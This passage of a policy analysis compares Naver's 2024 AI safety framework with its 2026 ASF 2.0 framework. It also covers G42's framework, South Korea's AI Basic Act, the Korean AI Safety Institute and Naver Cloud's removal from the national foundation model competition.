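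The study also grades documents rather than conduct. Naver would receive the same score whether it tested its models more thoroughly than its framework suggests or skipped the evaluations altogether. The marks don't show whether a rule is good, either. Naver earned its 90% without having to explain why a sixfold increase was the right trigger rather than a threefold one. These limits make the overall percentage a poor measure of how safe Naver is. They do less to excuse the low marks for thresholds and security, because the Commitments require both.

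### The other signatories from Asia and the Gulf

Seven of the twenty signatories have their headquarters in Asia or the Gulf. By late 2025, only two of the seven, Naver and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, had published frameworks that SaferAI and METR counted. Their counts excluded Samsung's framework for consumer devices. Stelling and colleagues list the Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, and China's Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax among the companies that had not published a framework despite their commitment. The list also includes Mistral and Inflection AI, which are based outside Asia and the Gulf.

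G42 is the most useful comparison for Naver because both companies work closely with their home governments and trail the American leaders. It scored 24%, third behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Its framework creates a governance board and names the four members, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. G42 promises internal reports on its evaluations at least every six months, annual external audits, and more detailed information for the government of the United Arab Emirates. It also sets security levels for its model weights, including one at which even a state-sponsored group should be "highly unlikely" to obtain them.

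The comparison makes G42 look somewhat better than it should. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses, and G42 published in February 2025, when it had more examples to learn from than Naver had in June 2024. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that ambitious promises may be easy for companies outside the frontier to make, because they face less pressure to carry them out. Naver could have made similar promises just as easily. It had almost eight months before the deadline to add thresholds and security measures but left the framework unchanged.

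The companies that missed the deadline did not publish frameworks later. Zhu's 2026 collection of frameworks covered the same twelve companies that SaferAI had graded.

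## The 2026 framework and Korean AI law

Naver left its 2024 framework in place for two years. In the meantime South Korea passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Naver set up an AI Safety Center in March and published a new framework, the NAVER AI Safety Framework 2.0 (ASF 2.0), on 7 July.

NAVER (2026) gives three reasons for the revision. The first is that Naver now builds AI into its search, shopping and other services, a strategy it calls "On-Service AI", and the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. Inventing a café's opening hours is a nuisance, for example, but inventing the dose of a medicine could kill someone. The second is that Naver now combines several models in one service, some of them from other companies, whereas in 2024 a service typically relied on a single large language model. The third is the new law.

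### Nine risks and three levels

ASF 2.0 names three groups to protect: users, other members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem". For each group, it names three things to protect: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. The combinations make nine risk categories.

Naver's shopping agent could cause several of these harms. It could endanger the user and the neighbours by recommending a faulty heater that caught fire, damage the economic value of the ecosystem by steering orders away from honest small sellers, or discriminate by offering older customers worse deals. These examples are invented, because the framework lists the nine combinations without illustrating them. One combination, the physical safety of the ecosystem, is hard to picture.

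Naver then uses an "impact assessment matrix" to decide how much care a service needs. The "special domain" covers areas where the AI Basic Act recognises high-impact AI, such as health care and lending. Everything else is the "general domain".

| Type of service | Risk level | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High | Assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating afterwards |
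| Special domain, low impact | Notable | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad use | Notable | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow use | Low | Sets up safety measures, then deals with problems after launch |

AI Tab, which Naver introduced in June 2026, is a search agent that answers questions and helps users act on the answers. It serves the general public on almost any subject, so it belongs in the general domain with broad use. Its risk level would be "notable", and Naver would have to set up safety measures before launch.

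AI Tab becomes harder to classify as it grows. *If You Don't Know, Just Ask* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver planned to add real estate and health services in the second half of the year. A function that finds a clinic's address would probably have a low impact and leave AI Tab at the "notable" level, but one that advises a user whether chest pain needs an ambulance should count as high impact and go through a full assessment before launch. Naver gives no measure of "high" or "low" impact, so its staff would have to judge which applies.

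The process for each of the three levels ends in a launch. Naver promises to evaluate whether each service meets "our safety standards", which implies that a service could fail. But the framework doesn't include those standards or specify what happens to a service that falls short.

### The review process and the AI Safety Center

Naver applies the framework to each service through CHEC 2.0, a consultation between the team building the service and the AI Safety Center. The original CHEC, which began in 2022, dealt with ethics. In its account of a presentation at the UN in Geneva, Naver contrasts the original process with "unilateral inspections" because it brings social concerns into planning and development (NAVER, 2024). CHEC 2.0 adds safety and covers a service from planning until after launch. This fulfilled Naver's 2024 promise to build its safety framework into CHEC. Naver applied CHEC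 2.0 to AI Tab at every stage from design to launch, according to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026).

Oversight has three layers. The service teams carry out the safety work. Above them, the AI Safety Center and the risk management working group sit under the chief corporate responsibility officer. The board makes the final decisions through its risk management committee. The new centre clearly improves on the 2024 arrangement because it gives AI safety a dedicated staff. Naver describes it as independent, although it also supports and trains the teams it oversees. The framework still has no rule on which risks must be reported to the board.

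Naver also promised regular progress reports, and published the first on 16 September 2026. According to *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* ("Naver unveils AI safety management system 'ASF 2.0'") (정, 2026), it contains examples of the framework in use. The headline of Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) mentions 110 risks and 10,000 checks. These numbers indicate substantial work, but safety is hard to judge from them without the pass mark and the number of failures. Even so, the promise to publish such reports is an addition to the 2024 framework.

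### What Naver left out

| | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI systems, especially frontier models | AI services, including those that combine models |
| Loss of control | One of two main risks | Absent |
| Misuse | Names biochemical weapons | Absorbed into nine service risks; no mention of weapons |
| Timing of tests | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
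| Strictest outcome | Do not deploy | Impact assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards |
| Final decision | Board or its risk committee | Board or its risk committee |
| Publishing results | No promise | Regular progress reports |
| Outside involvement | University partners and public red-teaming | Also advice from independent experts on evaluations and key decisions |
| Mention of the Commitments | None | None |

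Naver writes that the nine categories build on the misuse risks in the 2024 framework. It doesn't explain what happened to loss of control, the other half of that framework. The omission is odd because Naver acknowledges near the end that AI agents now "autonomously reason and act within the scope delegated by users", which is a reason to test for loss of control more often.

Naver might reply that the 2024 rules still apply to its models and that ASF 2.0 only adds rules for services. It still hosts the old framework in English and Korean, and both covers name the AI Safety Center as the manager. The centre did not exist until March 2026, so Naver must have edited the files since then rather than simply forgotten them.

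But neither framework states that the 2024 rules remain in force. Naver now calls the old document "ASF Beta", a label software companies use for trial versions, and Lee's article on the launch describes ASF 2.0 as an updated version of it. The new text also gives the AI Safety Center a role that the old one gave to the Future AI Center. The more natural reading is therefore that ASF 2.0 replaced the 2024 rules, though Naver has not settled the matter.

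If Naver did replace the framework, its three reasons only partly satisfy the clause in the Commitments that lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. They explain why Naver added rules for services, but not why it removed the tests for its models. When a service combines three models, any of them might still be able to help someone make a weapon. Naver could have argued that a trigger based on training compute is impractical for another company's model, because that company may not disclose the figure. That would have been a fair reason to change the trigger for outside models, but not to abandon it for Naver's own.

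### What the AI Basic Act requires

The new law does not fill the gap. For the most powerful models, Article 32 requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a risk management system and report the results to the science minister. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three conditions for these duties. Training must have taken at least 10²⁶ operations, the model must use cutting-edge technology, and it must be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights.

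HyperCLOVA X did not meet these conditions when the law took effect. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports the government's view that no existing model met them, in Korea or abroad. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that the government expected models to exceed the compute threshold soon. It also noted that the European Union's threshold is 10²⁵, a tenth of Korea's.

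A mid-sized developer's training runs fall far below the Korean threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a fragment of text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6% of the threshold. Naver's old sixfold trigger was voluntary but stricter than the law in one respect, because it had no minimum size and could apply to any new HyperCLOVA X model that was sufficiently better than the last.

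Two other parts of the Act matter more to Naver's current business. Article 31 covers generative AI, which Naver uses in several services. Naver must tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI and label the output. Digital Today explains that a logo or on-screen notice is enough while the output stays inside the service, but the rules are stricter once a user downloads or shares it. An invisible watermark can then meet part of the requirement for ordinary content, but a deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise. The section of ASF 2.0 on communicating with users follows these duties closely.

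Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain areas. The list in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, includes health care, transport, hiring, loan assessments and the grading of pupils. Naver must check whether each of its AI services falls into this class. If one does, Naver must:

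- manage its risks and protect its users
- prepare a plan for explaining the AI
- have people supervise it
- keep records of these measures for five years
- publish the main points of its plans and the names of the people in charge

In January 2026 the government believed that no service in Korea qualified as high-impact AI. Seungmin Helen Lee criticises the definition as unclear in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), so Naver can't be sure that a future health or lending service would fall outside it. The matrix in ASF 2.0 partly avoids this problem because it sorts services by area. A health function could fall within Naver's special domain even if the government did not class it as high-impact AI.

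The maximum fine under the Act is only 30 million won (about $20,000), less than two minutes of Naver's 2023 revenue. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. The Act therefore puts little pressure on Naver before 2027 at the earliest.

In MLex's *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024), Ha Jung-woo, Naver's best-known AI expert, advised the government and parliament to focus on narrower laws that would promote the AI industry and educate users, instead of spending time on one basic act. Parliament passed the basic act four months later. Ha had a point about the Act's breadth, since much of it still needs clarification. But a narrow law can also be strict, as California's Senate Bill 53 on frontier developers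 shows. Ha's proposals were for promotion and education, and wouldn't have made Naver's pledge enforceable.

### The Korean AI Safety Institute

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, six months after President Yoon announced it at the Seoul summit. The AI Basic Act later gave it a legal basis. The institute studies AI risks and tests models, so it is the obvious body to provide the home-government evaluations that companies should consider under the Commitments.

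The institute kept its results private for its first year and a half. In June 2026 ZDNet Korea reported that the institute would gradually publish its evaluations of major Korean and foreign models. This could give outsiders their first independent evidence about a Naver model, if the institute tests one. In ASF 2.0 Naver lists the institute among its partners for discussion and sharing experience, but does not promise to submit models for testing. The institute's capacity is also limited. In September ZDNet Korea reported that only six people were evaluating AI safety in South Korea.

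Newsway reported in October that Naver and its rival Kakao were combining their own assessments with outside verification as they extended safety checks to services and agents. This goes beyond the 2024 framework, which had no outside review.

### The national foundation model project

The government was running a competition to develop a national AI foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others could build on. Naver's subsidiary Naver Cloud led one of the five competing teams. In January 2026, a week before the AI Basic Act took effect, the science ministry removed Naver Cloud after the first round, as reported in The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

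The reason was that Naver Cloud had used open-source encoders, the components that turn video and sound into a form the model can process. The licences allowed this, but the ministry's minimum standard for originality required teams to train their models from newly initialised weights, so that the models did not inherit what another developer's model had learned. The ministry decided that Naver Cloud had not met this standard. Naver accepted the decision and chose not to compete for a place that the ministry had reopened.

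The ministry disqualified Naver's model for how the team had built it, so the decision doesn't show that the model was weak. It is more damaging to Naver's reputation for sovereign AI, because the company's own government had ruled that its model was not independent enough. Six months later, in ASF 2.0, Naver described mixing internal and external models as a normal feature of modern services. That is reasonable for a search product, but it suggests that Naver is becoming less of a frontier developer.

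The three teams that advanced were LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. SK Telecom hoped to expand its model to around a trillion parameters. The government had chosen the three Korean companies to build its most ambitious models, but none of them has signed the Commitments. Naver, which had signed, was turning towards services.

Naver is also absent from the main new effort to set frontier safety standards. In its September report, ZDNet Korea described plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a joint standards body, provisionally called SAFA, which could start work in late 2026 or early 2027. The body would cover how to test frontier models and respond to safety incidents. Kim Myung-joo, who heads the Korean AI Safety Institute, warned that Korea needed its own frontier technology and evaluation skills to have a say in such discussions.

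### Whether the change suits Naver

There is a good case for a framework centred on services. Naver has chosen not to compete with the largest American companies on the performance of general-purpose models. Tens of millions of people use its services, and its AI is much more likely to give a misleading health answer or lead to a bad purchase than to help someone build a biological weapon. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would probably look for a more capable model. When Naver uses another company's model, that company is usually better placed to test it for dangerous capabilities. Naver also gave up less than the comparison suggests, because its quarterly tests had never had a result that would stop a model.

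The case against is that Naver signed a pledge about severe risks, and ASF 2.0 doesn't focus on them. Protecting "life and physical safety" could include preventing a biological attack, but the framework has no test for that danger and no threshold at which it becomes intolerable. Naver still develops its own models and has never publicly withdrawn its description of HyperCLOVA X as a frontier model, but ASF 2.0 doesn't mention HyperCLOVA X. A customer abroad that runs a Naver model on its own computers may never use the services that CHEC 2.0 reviews.

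The second case is stronger, because Naver could have adopted all of ASF 2.0 and still kept a short section on its own models, with the kind of inexpensive early tests that METR's template suggests for developers behind the frontier. Without that section, ASF 2.0 is a better guide for the team behind AI Tab than the 2024 framework was, but it fits the Commitments less well.
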